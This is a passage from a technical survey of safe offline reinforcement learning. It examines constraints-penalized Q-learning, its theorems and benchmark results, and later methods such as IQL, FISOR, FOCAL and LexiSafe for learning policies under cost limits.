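One more difficulty belongs to constrained learning alone: the Lagrangian game updates the multiplier after every intermediate policy $\pi_k$. Hong and colleagues trace the problem to the different ways in which errors hurt the two players. The policy player's loss is a sum of differences $J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_k)$ in price-adjusted reward between the optimal policy and the current one. As in the bandit proof, one-sided estimates that are accurate on $\pi^*$ suffice to control it. The multiplier player's loss is a sum of terms

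$$(\lambda_k-\lambda^*)\,\big(\tau-J_c(\pi_k)\big),$$

and the right move depends on the sign of $\tau-J_c(\pi_k)$. That takes an estimate of the cost of $\pi_k$ itself, a policy that may be far from both the optimum and the data.

Suppose the game in the three-action example starts from the uniform policy, a common choice. A and B contribute $(0.1+0.5)/3=0.2$ to its cost. C could contribute anything from 0 to 0.33, since the data contain nothing about it. The total is therefore between 0.2 and 0.53, a range that includes the limit of 0.3, and more records of A and B do not narrow it. The multiplier should go up because the true cost is 0.5, but it goes down because the fitted cost is 0.23.

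Using the upper end of the range would push the multiplier in the safe direction, and this is easy with so few actions. With large function classes, finding the upper end requires the hard optimization described above. Critics that are easier to work with, such as those of Hong and colleagues, bound the difference in cost between two policies but not the cost of either one, which is what the limit applies to.

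*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) explains that the multiplier updates become unreliable as a result, and that strong coverage requirements return indirectly. PDCA, the algorithm of Hong and colleagues, assumes that the data cover every candidate policy. The later method WSAC avoids this assumption by using a reference policy.

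## Marking unseen actions as unsafe: constraints-penalized Q-learning

Counting records and searching a function class for its worst member are impractical when neural networks are trained on a robot with continuous actions, where almost every recorded state-action pair occurs only once. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) proposed a less computationally demanding form of pessimism for this setting. Its algorithm, constraints-penalized Q-learning (CPQ), detects actions that look unlike the data and pushes their estimated cost above the limit, so the learner avoids them for the same reason it avoids actions known to be dangerous.

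### Two constraints that can conflict

Xu and colleagues start from a simpler fix, which they argue against. Offline reinforcement learning already had methods for keeping a policy close to the behavior policy $\pi_\beta$, and safe reinforcement learning already had the Lagrangian. Combining the two means learning a reward critic $Q_r$ and a cost critic $Q_c$ by Bellman regression and then solving

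$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q_r(s,a)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q_c(s,a)]\le\tau,\qquad \mathrm{Div}(\pi,\pi_\beta)\le\xi.$$

Here $\mathrm{Div}$ measures the distance between two distributions, such as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and $\xi$ is a small number. Two methods of this type became standard baselines. BCQ-Lagrangian adds a cost multiplier to BCQ, by Fujimoto and colleagues, which samples actions from a generative model of the data and perturbs them slightly. BEAR-Lagrangian adds a cost multiplier to BEAR, which penalizes a sample-based distance between the policy and the data.

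Sometimes no policy can satisfy both constraints because the data mix safe and unsafe behavior. This happens in the three-action example if the cost limit drops from 0.3 to 0.15 and $\xi=0.1$. The data are 60% action A and 40% action B, and a policy meets the new limit only if it takes B at most 12.5% of the time. A policy that takes B 12.5% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.185 from the data, which is more than $\xi$ allows. Among policies that stay within $\xi$, the lowest expected cost is about 0.18, still above the limit. Both multipliers then keep rising, and the reward has less and less influence on the policy.

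Deleting the unsafe records makes the constraints compatible but also removes the high-reward transitions. In the example, only A would remain, giving a reward of 0.4, while the best policy within the stricter limit earns 0.45. Xu and colleagues argue that a good method should instead stitch together pieces of safe and unsafe trajectories.

Their argument is strongest against divergences that compare proportions. A rule that only forbids actions without records would allow every mixture of A and B, and the conflict would disappear. BCQ is closer to such a rule than a KL penalty is. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) describe another weakness of the combined approach in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*. The two critics, the policy and the multiplier all learn from one another, so a small error in any of them can spread to the rest and destabilize training.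 Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, still present this formulation as the usual expectation-based approach before replacing it with limits on individual states.

### The three steps of CPQ

CPQ first needs a way to recognize unusual actions. Before learning any values, it trains a conditional variational autoencoder on the data. This is a pair of neural networks. Given a state, the encoder turns an action into a normal distribution over a short code $z$, and the decoder reconstructs the action from the code. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes codes whose distribution differs from the standard normal. An action unlike the recorded ones should therefore receive an unusual code. For a single code dimension with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference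 is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\tfrac12\big(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\big),$$

which is 0 for the standard normal and 4.5 for a code with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. BCQ and BEAR use similar networks to generate actions, whereas CPQ uses its network only as a detector. At each recorded state, it samples several actions from the current policy and flags those whose KL value is at least a threshold $d$.

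The first step is to raise the cost of the flagged actions. Writing $\nu$ for their distribution and $\mathcal T^\pi Q_c$ for the Bellman update with cost in place of reward, the cost critic solves

$$\min_{Q_c}\ \mathbb E_{D}\big[(Q_c-\mathcal T^\pi Q_c)^2\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb E_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\nu}[Q_c(s,a)].$$

The first term is the regression that FQE also uses. The second pushes the critic to assign flagged actions a high cost, and it is zero when the detector flags nothing. The survey *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) presents this objective as an extension of conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the reward estimates of actions that the policy chooses and raises those of recorded actions. Xu and colleagues explain that they did not reverse the signs of CQL and apply it to cost, because that would raise the estimated cost of everything the policy does,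 including safe recorded actions.

The weight $\alpha$ need not be set by hand. CPQ can treat it as a multiplier and solve

$$\min_{Q_c}\max_{\alpha\ge0}\ \mathbb E_D\big[(Q_c-\mathcal T^\pi Q_c)^2\big]-\alpha\big(\mathbb E_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\nu}[Q_c(s,a)]-1.5\,\tau\big).$$

$\alpha$ grows while the average cost of flagged actions is below a target of 1.5 times the limit, and shrinks once the average passes that target. Xu and colleagues used the factor 1.5 in all their tasks. Because the target applies to the average, individual flagged actions can stay under the limit. With a limit of $\tau=30$, the target is 45, which the critic could meet by giving half of the flagged actions a cost of 70 and the other half a cost of 20, so the second half would still count as safe.

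The second step updates the reward critic. The obvious choice would be to plug the new cost critic into a Lagrangian, but Xu and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this worked poorly. They call the cost critic "distorted", because its values for flagged actions are too high by design and the excess leaks into nearby recorded actions. CPQ therefore uses the cost critic only as a yes-or-no filter. Let $\chi(s,a)$ be 1 if $Q_c(s,a)\le\tau$ and 0 otherwise. For each record, the regression target of the reward critic is

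$$y=r+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\chi(s',a')\,Q_r(s',a')\big].$$

A next action whose estimated cost exceeds the limit adds nothing to the current action's value, whether the estimate is high because CPQ flagged the action as unusual or because the data show it to be dangerous.

The third step applies the same filter to the choice of policy:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\chi(s,a)\,Q_r(s,a)\big].$$

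The policy objective contains neither a cost multiplier nor a divergence penalty, so the two constraints no longer compete. CPQ trains two reward critics and uses the smaller value in the regression target to reduce overestimation. It trains only one cost critic, because the smaller of two cost estimates would tend to be too low. The analogous choice for costs would be to use the larger of two estimates, as Keswani and colleagues do for their safety critic.

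### What the filter does to an average limit

In the original example, with a limit of 0.3, suppose that the detector flags action C, which has no records. CPQ raises C's fitted cost from 0.1 to about 0.45, so the filter excludes it. This prevents the failure of CBPL, which returned C with a true cost of 0.9. But the filter also excludes B, which has a cost of 0.5. The filtered rewards are 0.4 for A and 0 for B and C, so a policy that takes B with probability $p$ and A otherwise scores $0.4(1-p)$. CPQ therefore returns A alone, with a reward of 0.4 and a cost of 0.1, a third of the limit. An equal mixture of A and B earns 0.6 and has a cost exactly at the limit.

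The filter is stricter than the original constraint, and more data would not change that. The original problem limits a policy's average cost, whereas the filter limits the expected future cost of each action in each state. With accurate cost estimates, a policy that passes the filter everywhere also meets the average limit, but many good policies fail the filter. Suppose a policy reaches some state in 1% of episodes, and the best action there has a future cost of $2\tau$. This adds at most $0.02\tau$ to the average, yet the filter discards all reward from that point on.

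In such a state, every action scores zero, so the third step also cannot distinguish an action with a cost of $2\tau$ from one with a cost of $20\tau$. FISOR, an algorithm by Zheng and colleagues, addresses this by splitting the states. It maximizes reward where some policy can avoid all violations and minimizes future violations elsewhere. CPQ can also fail to guide the policy in a state that does have safe actions. The filter is a step function, so if all the actions that the policy currently samples there are over the limit, the objective is flat around them and its gradient with respect to the action does not point towards the safe ones.

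Replacing a blocked value with zero is pessimistic only if zero is a bad outcome. Xu and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and some maximum, which makes zero the worst possible value. With negative rewards, the filter can favor unsafe actions. If the safe actions in a state have a value of $-5$, an unsafe action scores 0 after filtering and is chosen. This could happen in practice, since HalfCheetah, one of their test tasks, gives a negative reward when the robot runs backwards. Adding a large enough constant to all rewards makes them nonnegative and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged as long as episodes never end early. But it also makes zero a harsher penalty relative to the values of safe actions, so the constant has to be tuned.

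Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, replace the zero with a learned ceiling on the reward estimates of unsafe and unseen pairs. They work out how low the ceiling must be by comparing two extremes: an action that earns the maximum reward for $H$ steps before it leads to an unsafe state, and a safe action that earns the minimum forever. For the safe action to rank higher, the value assigned to the unsafe state must be below

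$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(r_{\max}-\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}\Big).$$

The printed condition omits the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, because the ceiling is a per-step reward in the derivation but the algorithm applies it to the whole value. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and $H=10$, the threshold is about $-10.6$, so zero is not always low enough, even when rewards are non-negative. This matters less for CPQ than the calculation suggests, because its filter also blocks the first action if the estimated cost of the later violation exceeds the limit.

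### Theorem 1 and its proof

Xu and colleagues prove two theorems about CPQ. The first concerns the raised cost critic, in the idealized case of a table with one entry per state-action pair. Setting the derivative of the first step's objective to zero gives

$$Q_c^{k+1}=\mathcal T^\pi Q_c^{k}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,u,\qquad u(s,a)=\frac{\nu(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}.$$

Every round of regression therefore adds a surcharge of $\frac{\alpha}{2}u$ to the ordinary update. The surcharges accumulate, and the critic settles at

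$$\widehat Q_c=Q_c+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}u,$$

where $Q_c$ is the true cost and $P^\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities between state-action pairs under the policy. The theorem defines an out-of-distribution action as one with $\pi_\beta/\nu\le\epsilon$, and its conclusion is that $\widehat Q_c\ge\tau$ for all such actions if $\alpha$ is at least

$$\max\Big\{2\epsilon\,\max_{s,a}\,(\tau-Q_c)(I-\gamma P^\pi),\ 0\Big\}.$$

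The theorem assumes that $\nu$ puts weight only on actions that the behavior policy sometimes takes. It therefore covers rare actions but not actions with no records, which are the reason for the method. For those actions, $u$ is infinite and no squared error limits the table entry, so any positive $\alpha$ pushes it up without limit. This would exclude the action, but the infinite cost would also spread to every earlier action that might lead to it. A neural network behaves less extremely because its weights are shared between actions, and the automatic $\alpha$ stops raising the values once their average reaches its target, but the theorem describes neither mechanism.

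The proof also contains an error. Xu and colleagues justify the condition on $\alpha$ by saying that $I-\gamma P^\pi$ has no negative entries. In fact, its off-diagonal entries are $-\gamma$ times transition probabilities, so they are zero or negative. The inverse is the matrix without negative entries, since it equals $I+\gamma P^\pi+\gamma^2(P^\pi)^2+\dots$

The mistake changes the result. If the printed condition is read as a matrix acting on the function $\tau-Q_c$, it requires only $\alpha\ge2\epsilon\max_{s,a}\big((1-\gamma)\tau-c(s,a)\big)$, because $(I-\gamma P^\pi)Q_c=c$. Suppose a flagged action has $u=1/\epsilon$ and no cost, and the policy then follows recorded actions with no cost or surcharge. The smallest permitted value, $\alpha=2\epsilon(1-\gamma)\tau$, gives the flagged action an estimated cost of $(1-\gamma)\tau$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\tau=30$, that is 0.3 instead of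 the claimed 30, so the filter allows the action.

A slightly larger $\alpha$ repairs the theorem. All terms in the series for the inverse are non-negative and the first is $I$, so $(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}u\ge u$ in every entry. On out-of-distribution actions $u\ge1/\epsilon$, and hence $\widehat Q_c\ge Q_c+\alpha/(2\epsilon)$. This is at least $\tau$ whenever

$$\alpha\ \ge\ 2\epsilon\,\max_{s,a}\,\max\{\tau-Q_c(s,a),\,0\}.$$

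Since costs are non-negative, $\alpha=2\epsilon\tau$ always suffices, which is 6 when $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\tau=30$. Two later papers, one by Tao and colleagues and the other *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), repeat the claim about the signs in their own versions of the theorem. Replacing $\epsilon$ with the largest ratio of data probability to flagged probability lets the same argument repair both versions.

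The formula for $\widehat Q_c$ also contradicts the statement that a suitable $\alpha$ raises only the out-of-distribution values. The inverse spreads each increase to all the state-action pairs from which the policy can reach a flagged action. Suppose a recorded action has a true cost of 27 and the limit is 30. In the next state, the policy takes a flagged action 10% of the time, and CPQ has raised the cost of that action from 5 to 45. The estimate for the recorded action then rises by $0.99\times0.1\times40\approx4$ to about 31, so the filter rejects an action that is safe and well covered by the data. The effect fades if the policy stops sampling the flagged action.

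### Theorem 2 and the states the policy visits

The second theorem is about the final policy. It assumes that the squared errors of the filtered and the ordinary Bellman regressions are at most $\delta$ on the data. After many iterations, for every recorded state,

$$\widehat V_c\le\tau\qquad\text{and}\qquad \big|V_r^*-\widehat V_r\big|\le\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^3}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}}+\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{g}}\right)\sqrt\delta,$$

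where $V_r^*$ is the value of the optimal safe policy and $g$ is the smallest share of time that the behavior policy spends in any state the learned policy visits.

The first inequality bounds the learned cost value $\widehat V_c$, not the true cost that a user cares about. If every state has an action whose estimated cost is within the limit, the inequality follows almost directly from the filter, which favors such actions. Bounding the true cost also requires a critic that never underestimates it. The repaired Theorem 1 guarantees this for an exact table, but Theorem 2 has no term for the errors of a fitted cost critic. The second inequality likewise compares the optimal value with the learned estimate $\widehat V_r$, so it does not directly bound the return the policy will achieve.

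The term $g$ brings back a coverage assumption. If the learned policy visits a single state missing from the data, $g$ is zero and the bound is infinite. CPQ's pessimism applies to actions in recorded states, and the theorem assumes that the policy stays among those states. Even then the bound is loose. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$, $\epsilon=0.01$, rewards are at most 1 and the rarest visited state makes up 0.01% of the data. The factor in front of $\sqrt\delta$ is then about 40 million, while no policy can earn more than 100. The bound is informative only if the regression error $\sqrt\delta$ is below about 0.0000025.

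The position of $\epsilon$ in the bound also looks wrong. A policy that avoids all out-of-distribution actions has $\pi/\pi_\beta\le1/\epsilon$, so its density ratio can be as large as $1/(\epsilon g)$, and one would expect $1/\sqrt{\epsilon g}$ in place of $\sqrt{\epsilon/g}$. As printed, the second term shrinks as $\epsilon$ decreases at fixed $g$, which would mean that admitting rarer actions improves the guarantee.

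The three-action example is a counterexample if $V_r^*$ means the optimum of the constrained problem. The fit to the records is exact, so $\delta=0$ and the theorem implies that CPQ's value equals the optimal one, but CPQ's value is 0.4 and the optimum is 0.6. The inequality can hold only if "optimal safe policy" means the best policy that takes only actions that pass the filter.

### The robot experiments

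Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated MuJoCo robots: the one-legged Hopper, and the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The robots earned reward for running, and the cost of each step was the torque applied to the joints, a stand-in for motor wear. The limit on discounted cost was 30, which corresponds to an average of 0.3 per step if $\gamma=0.99$. Each data set had 2 million samples. Half came from a safe policy trained under the same limit with the online algorithm CPO (constrained policy optimization), and half came from an unsafe policy with higher reward, trained to convergence with an ordinary online algorithm.

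The baselines were BCQ-Lagrangian, BEAR-Lagrangian, CBPL and behavior cloning on the safe half of the data (BC-Safe). BC-Safe imitates the recorded actions, so comparing against it shows whether a method does more than copy. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps and was tested regularly on 10 episodes. CPQ earned more reward than the other methods while staying within the limit on all three robots. In BEAR-Lagrangian, the two multipliers rose in turn and diluted the influence of the reward, as expected from the argument about conflicting constraints. BCQ-Lagrangian did better, but its learning curves zigzagged.

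When Xu and colleagues ran CBPL with a variant of fitted Q iteration for continuous actions, it diverged on all three tasks. They attribute this to large value errors at unseen actions, which is plausible because the data come from two policies and cover a tiny part of the action space. But the experiment does not isolate the cause, and the neural networks may also have lacked Bellman completeness.

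CPQ's cost was sometimes well under the limit. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the detector flagging ordinary recorded actions, which leads the critic to inflate their cost. But as the three-action example shows, the per-action filter would have the same effect even with a perfect detector, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Xu and colleagues also retrained CPQ with different limits on the same data and found that it adapted well. BC-Safe cannot adapt this way because it only imitates a policy trained for one limit.

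The setup suits CPQ in one respect. Torque is a direct function of the action, and unusually large torques do incur high cost, so assigning high cost to unusual actions is often correct here. In other problems, an unusual action may be harmless, or dangerous only in certain states.

### Later tests and the distorted critic

Broader comparisons were less favorable. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) built data sets for 38 tasks from a wide mix of policies and trained each method with three cost limits and three random seeds. The table gives averages for two of their suites. SafetyGymnasium has 21 tasks, in which simulated robots press buttons, push boxes or run under a speed limit, and MetaDrive has nine driving tasks. Rewards are normalized so that 0 is the worst recorded return and 1 is the best.

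| Method | SafetyGymnasium reward | SafetyGymnasium normalized cost | SafetyGymnasium tasks within limit | MetaDrive reward | MetaDrive normalized cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.50 | 3.29 | 6 of 21 | 0.54 | 2.05 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 0.39 | 2.70 | 4 of 21 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| CPQ | 0.27 | 2.79 | 7 of 21 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34 | 0.75 | 17 of 21 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

CPQ can be either unsafe or too conservative. On one of the button tasks, its cost was 12.5 times the limit. On MetaDrive it had almost no cost, but it earned less reward than the worst recorded trajectory. Liu and colleagues trace both failures to errors in the cost estimates. CPQ's safety also depended strongly on the amount of data. On SafetyGymnasium, its reward fell and its cost rose sharply when Liu and colleagues relabeled up to 10% of the high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward.

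The benchmark includes the same three robots as the CPQ paper, with a speed limit instead of a torque limit. CPQ's normalized rewards were 0.14 on Hopper, 0.29 on HalfCheetah and 0.04 on Walker2d, and it broke the limit on Hopper. BC-Safe scored 0.36, 0.88 and 0.79, with a lower cost on all three. CPQ's advantage over imitation in the original experiments therefore did not hold with a different cost and more varied data.

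CPQ's results can also change greatly with the cost limit. Guo and colleagues ran the same public implementation on HalfCheetah with a limit of 10 violations per episode, where Liu and colleagues had used 20, 40 and 80. The normalized cost rose from 0.74 to 97.8. Each episode has 1,000 steps and every step over the speed limit counts as one violation, so the robot was speeding about 98% of the time. Guo and colleagues suggest that CPQ breaks limits because it accounts for unseen actions but not for unseen states, which is the gap that $g$ represents in Theorem 2. Their own method generates whole state-action pairs and raises the cost of any that a classifier marks as exceeding a cost budget.

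Researchers disagree somewhat about how much harm the distortion does. Guo and colleagues accept that raising the cost of marked pairs also raises it for acceptable pairs near the boundary, but they saw no noticeable loss of performance and describe the result as mildly conservative. However, their evidence comes from marking pairs that would exceed the budget, including recorded ones, so much of the increase falls on pairs that really do have high costs, whereas CPQ raises the cost of actions because they are unusual.

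*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) is more critical of conservative Q-learning methods in general, on the grounds that they cure the underestimation of cost at the price of worse policies. The alternative it proposes is to train several cost critics and compare the budget with

$$\overline Q_c(s,a)+k\cdot\mathrm{Std}_i\big(Q_c^{i}(s,a)\big),$$

the mean of their estimates plus $k$ standard deviations. The margin is then large where the critics disagree and small where they agree, without a detector to draw a line between usual and unusual actions. It still shrinks the set of policies that count as safe, and critics that share an architecture and a data set can agree on a wrong value.

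CPQ has no other safeguard when its detector misses an unseen action. The first step leaves the reward critic unchanged, so any inflated reward estimate remains. In the three-action example, if the detector missed C, C would pass with its fitted cost of 0.1 and its fitted reward of 0.9 would beat A's 0.4, so CPQ would choose the same policy as CBPL. The third step makes such a miss more likely to matter because it searches for the highest reward estimate among all actions that pass. Tao and colleagues raise the cost estimates of unseen pairs and also lower their reward estimates, but they find those pairs with another variational autoencoder, so a pair that the detector misses receives neither correction.

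## Learning values only from recorded actions

CPQ needs a detector because its regression targets include actions chosen by the learned policy, some of which are not in the dataset. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), keeps such actions out of its targets by evaluating only recorded actions during training. An inflated estimate for an unseen action therefore never affects other estimates.

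### The expectile loss

The target in Q-learning needs the value of the best next action. IQL estimates this value with a second function, $V(s)$, and fits the two functions together:

$$\min_Q\ \mathbb E_D\big[(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a))^2\big],\qquad \min_V\ \mathbb E_D\big[L_\omega(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big],\qquad L_\omega(u)=|\omega-\mathbb 1(u<0)|\,u^2.$$

With $\omega=0.5$, the second loss is an ordinary squared error, and $V(s)$ is the average value of the recorded actions in $s$. A larger $\omega$ makes it more costly for $V$ to lie below a recorded value than above it, which pushes $V$ up. Setting the derivative to zero gives

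$$\omega\,\mathbb E\big[(Q-V)_+\big]=(1-\omega)\,\mathbb E\big[(V-Q)_+\big],$$

where the subscript $+$ keeps only positive differences and the averages run over the recorded actions in the state. The solution is called the $\omega$-expectile. As $\omega$ approaches 1, it approaches the highest $Q(s,a)$ among actions that the behavior policy sometimes takes.

In the three-action example, 60% of the records show action A with reward 0.4 and 40% show B with reward 0.8. The condition becomes $0.4\,\omega(0.8-V)=0.6\,(1-\omega)(V-0.4)$, and $V$ is 0.56 for $\omega=0.5$, 0.64 for 0.7, 0.74 for 0.9 and 0.79 for 0.99. The inflated estimate of 0.9 for action C does not affect $V$, because C has no records. If B made up only 1% of the records, $\omega=0.9$ would give $V=0.43$, so a good but rare action raises $V$ only slightly.

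Fitting $Q$ in a separate regression prevents lucky outcomes from inflating its estimate. Suppose an action leads to an outcome worth 1 with probability 10% and to nothing otherwise. Squared error gives the correct value of 0.1. An expectile loss with $\omega=0.9$ applied directly to the outcomes would give 0.5, because it would put extra weight on high outcomes even when they result from luck rather than a better action.

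### Weighted behavior cloning

These two regressions produce values but no policy. To get one, IQL imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to the better ones:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_D\big[e^{\,b\,A(s,a)}\log\pi(a\mid s)\big],\qquad A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

The exact solution is proportional to $\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,e^{bA(s,a)}$, so an action with no records has probability zero. In the example, B's share is 50% for $b=1$, 69% for $b=3$ and 97% for $b=10$. A neural network only approximates this solution and can still output unseen actions when deployed. If half of the recorded actions at an obstacle steer left and half steer right, a policy that outputs a single bell curve may drive straight ahead.

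The exponential also magnifies errors. Keswani and colleagues show that a normally distributed error in $A$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the average weight by $e^{b^2\sigma^2/2}$, or 1.6 when $b\sigma=1$ and 7.4 when $b\sigma=2$. Implementations usually cap the weights, but this gives the same weight to every action that would otherwise exceed the cap.

### Which way the cost expectile should lean

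For cost, the choice between a lower and an upper expectile depends on what the estimate is for. A lower expectile, with the asymmetry reversed, approximates the lowest cost that any recorded action achieves, which is needed to decide whether a state can be made safe. An upper expectile approximates the highest cost of any recorded action, which is pessimistic. Neither expectile estimates the cost of a policy that chooses actions for their reward.

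With costs of 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, and $\omega=0.7$, the lower expectile is 0.19 and the upper one is 0.34, so only the lower one is within the example's limit of 0.3. The policy from weighted cloning costs 0.30 for $b=1$, 0.38 for $b=3$ and 0.49 for $b=10$, while the cost critic stays the same. The upper expectile therefore underestimates the policy's cost for $b=3$ and $b=10$. It can also be far too cautious. If the same choice recurs at every step and $\gamma=0.99$, always taking A has a discounted cost of 10, but the upper expectile is about 34.

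Liu, Li and Zhang (2025), in *C2IQL*, take a different route and estimate cost under the same implicit policy as the reward. The idea follows from the expectile condition, which one can rewrite as

$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi_\omega(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a),\qquad \pi_\omega(a\mid s)\propto\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\cdot\begin{cases}\omega & Q(s,a)>V(s)\\ 1-\omega & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The reward expectile is thus an ordinary average under a reweighted behavior policy $\pi_\omega$, and averaging the costs with the same weights gives that policy's cost. With $\omega=0.7$, $\pi_\omega$ takes B 61% of the time and has a cost of 0.34. This equals the upper cost expectile only because B has both the higher reward and the higher cost. If the two rewards were swapped, the cost of $\pi_\omega$ would be 0.19, while the upper cost expectile would still be 0.34.

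Weighted cloning does not produce the implicit policy $\pi_\omega$, which multiplies the odds of an above-average action by $\omega/(1-\omega)$, however large its advantage. Cloning uses a factor that grows with the advantage. The two agree in the example at $b\approx2.1$, but a state with a different gap between its actions would need a different $b$. *AlignIQL* (2024) addresses this mismatch for problems without constraints by changing the extraction step so that the policy matches the learned values. The mismatch is more serious under a cost limit, because the critic's cost estimate can be within the limit but apply to a different policy from the one deployed. Fitted Q evaluation would estimate the cost of the extracted policy, but it would query unseen actions again.

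### Discounting and changing limits

Benchmarks limit the total number of violations per episode, but critics learn discounted sums. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 1,000 steps, ten violations at the start of an episode have a discounted cost of 9.6, while ten at the end have a cost of about 0.0005. Converting a limit of ten by assuming violations are spread evenly gives a discounted limit of roughly 1, so the late violations would barely count toward it. C2IQL trains a reconstruction model that recovers undiscounted costs from the discounted values. It also takes the limit as an input, so one trained model can handle several limits. On the 2023 benchmark, Liu, Li and Zhang report that C2IQL earned higher rewards than the baselines while meeting the limits at different thresholds.

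*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that Lagrangian methods struggle with a changing limit because the multiplier adapts to one limit during training, and changing that limit afterwards can make the optimization diverge. The paper's policy takes a target reward and a target cost as inputs, but its critics evaluate the policy's proposed actions, so it relies on an imitation loss to keep these actions close to the data. The method in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead trains several policies with different trade-offs between reward and cost, and switches between them when it runs. The version built on IQL met the limits on 34 of the benchmark's 38 tasks and had the highest reward on 18 of those.

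### States from which violation is avoidable

FISOR, the algorithm by Zheng and colleagues, has no cost budget at all. It looks for the states from which some policy can avoid every future violation, a notion from the branch of control theory called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Let $h(s)$ be $-1$ in a safe state and 25 in a state with a violation. A state is feasible if

$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\max_t h(s_t)\le0 .$$

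To learn this function, FISOR regresses $Q_h(s,a)$ on

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),V_h(s')\},$$

and fits $V_h$ as a lower expectile of $Q_h$ over the recorded actions. The lower expectile is the right choice here because feasibility concerns the safest available action. A maximum replaces the usual sum, so one violation counts as much as twenty.

The value 25 for violations determines how far ahead the critic can detect them. A state that leads unavoidably to a violation in $k$ steps gets the value $26\gamma^k-1$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this is positive up to $k=324$. With $h=1$ for violations, it would be positive only up to $k=68$, and states further from the violation would look feasible. In random environments the regression also averages over next states, so an action with less than about a 3.9% chance of an immediate violation gets a negative hazard value and counts as feasible,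 even though the definition of feasibility allows no violations.

FISOR then maximizes reward only where $V_h(s)\le0$. Unlike methods that limit average cost, it does not use a cost limit in training, so limits of 10 and 80 violations per episode lead to the same policy. If the costs in the three-action example are chances of violation, even A's 10% is above the threshold, so the state counts as infeasible and FISOR always takes A, for a reward of 0.4. The average limit of 0.3 allows a reward of 0.6 but does not rule out very bad episodes.

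FISOR extracts its policy by weighted regression into a diffusion model. This model can represent several actions per state but needs many denoising steps for each decision. FOCAL, the November 2026 method by Keswani and colleagues, keeps the feasibility critics but replaces the diffusion policy with a variational autoencoder, which generates an action in one pass. For 1,000 steps on Walker2d, FOCAL took 1.43 seconds and FISOR took about 18.

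FOCAL also gives up weighted cloning. It moves each recorded action slightly in the direction that raises the reward critic's estimate, or lowers the hazard critic's estimate if the state is infeasible, with a penalty on the squared distance moved. The variance of this update grows linearly, rather than exponentially, with the variance of the critic error. However, the critics now evaluate actions slightly outside the data. Keswani and colleagues bound how far the training target can move, but the bound does not cover the actions the policy decodes later. When it runs, FOCAL decodes 16 candidates, drops those with positive hazard and takes the one with the highest reward estimate, which again favors overestimated actions, though on a small scale.

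Keswani and colleagues compared methods on 26 benchmark tasks, allowing up to 10 violations per episode in SafetyGymnasium and 5 elsewhere. FISOR and FOCAL were the only methods whose average cost met the limit on every task. FOCAL earned more reward on average in SafetyGymnasium (0.47 against 0.33) and in the Bullet suite of simple running and circling robots (0.54 against 0.39), and about the same in MetaDrive. On one navigation task, however, FOCAL's normalized cost averaged 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10 over three training runs, which is possible only if one run had a cost of about 1.9 times the limit. The tests measure average cost per episode rather than safety in each state, which Keswani and colleagues state FOCAL does not guarantee.

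### Safety first, then reward: LexiSafe

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts safety strictly before reward. It trains IQL critics for reward and cost, using an upper expectile ($\omega=0.7$) for cost. In phase 1, weighted cloning with weights $e^{-b_cA_c}$ pulls the policy towards low-cost actions. Phase 2 continues training the same network with weights $e^{\,b_rA_r-\lambda A_c}$, so that the cost multiplier $\lambda$ preserves what the policy learned in phase 1.

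The analysis assumes full coverage, with a single concentrability coefficient $C$ for all policies under consideration, and realizable value functions for all of them. For a network with $p$ parameters and $L$ layers, $N$ records and costs of at most $c_{\max}$, the first theorem states that the phase 1 policy satisfies, with probability $1-\delta$,

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{safe}})\le\tau+O\left(\frac{c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,(pL\log p+\log(1/\delta))}{N}}\right).$$

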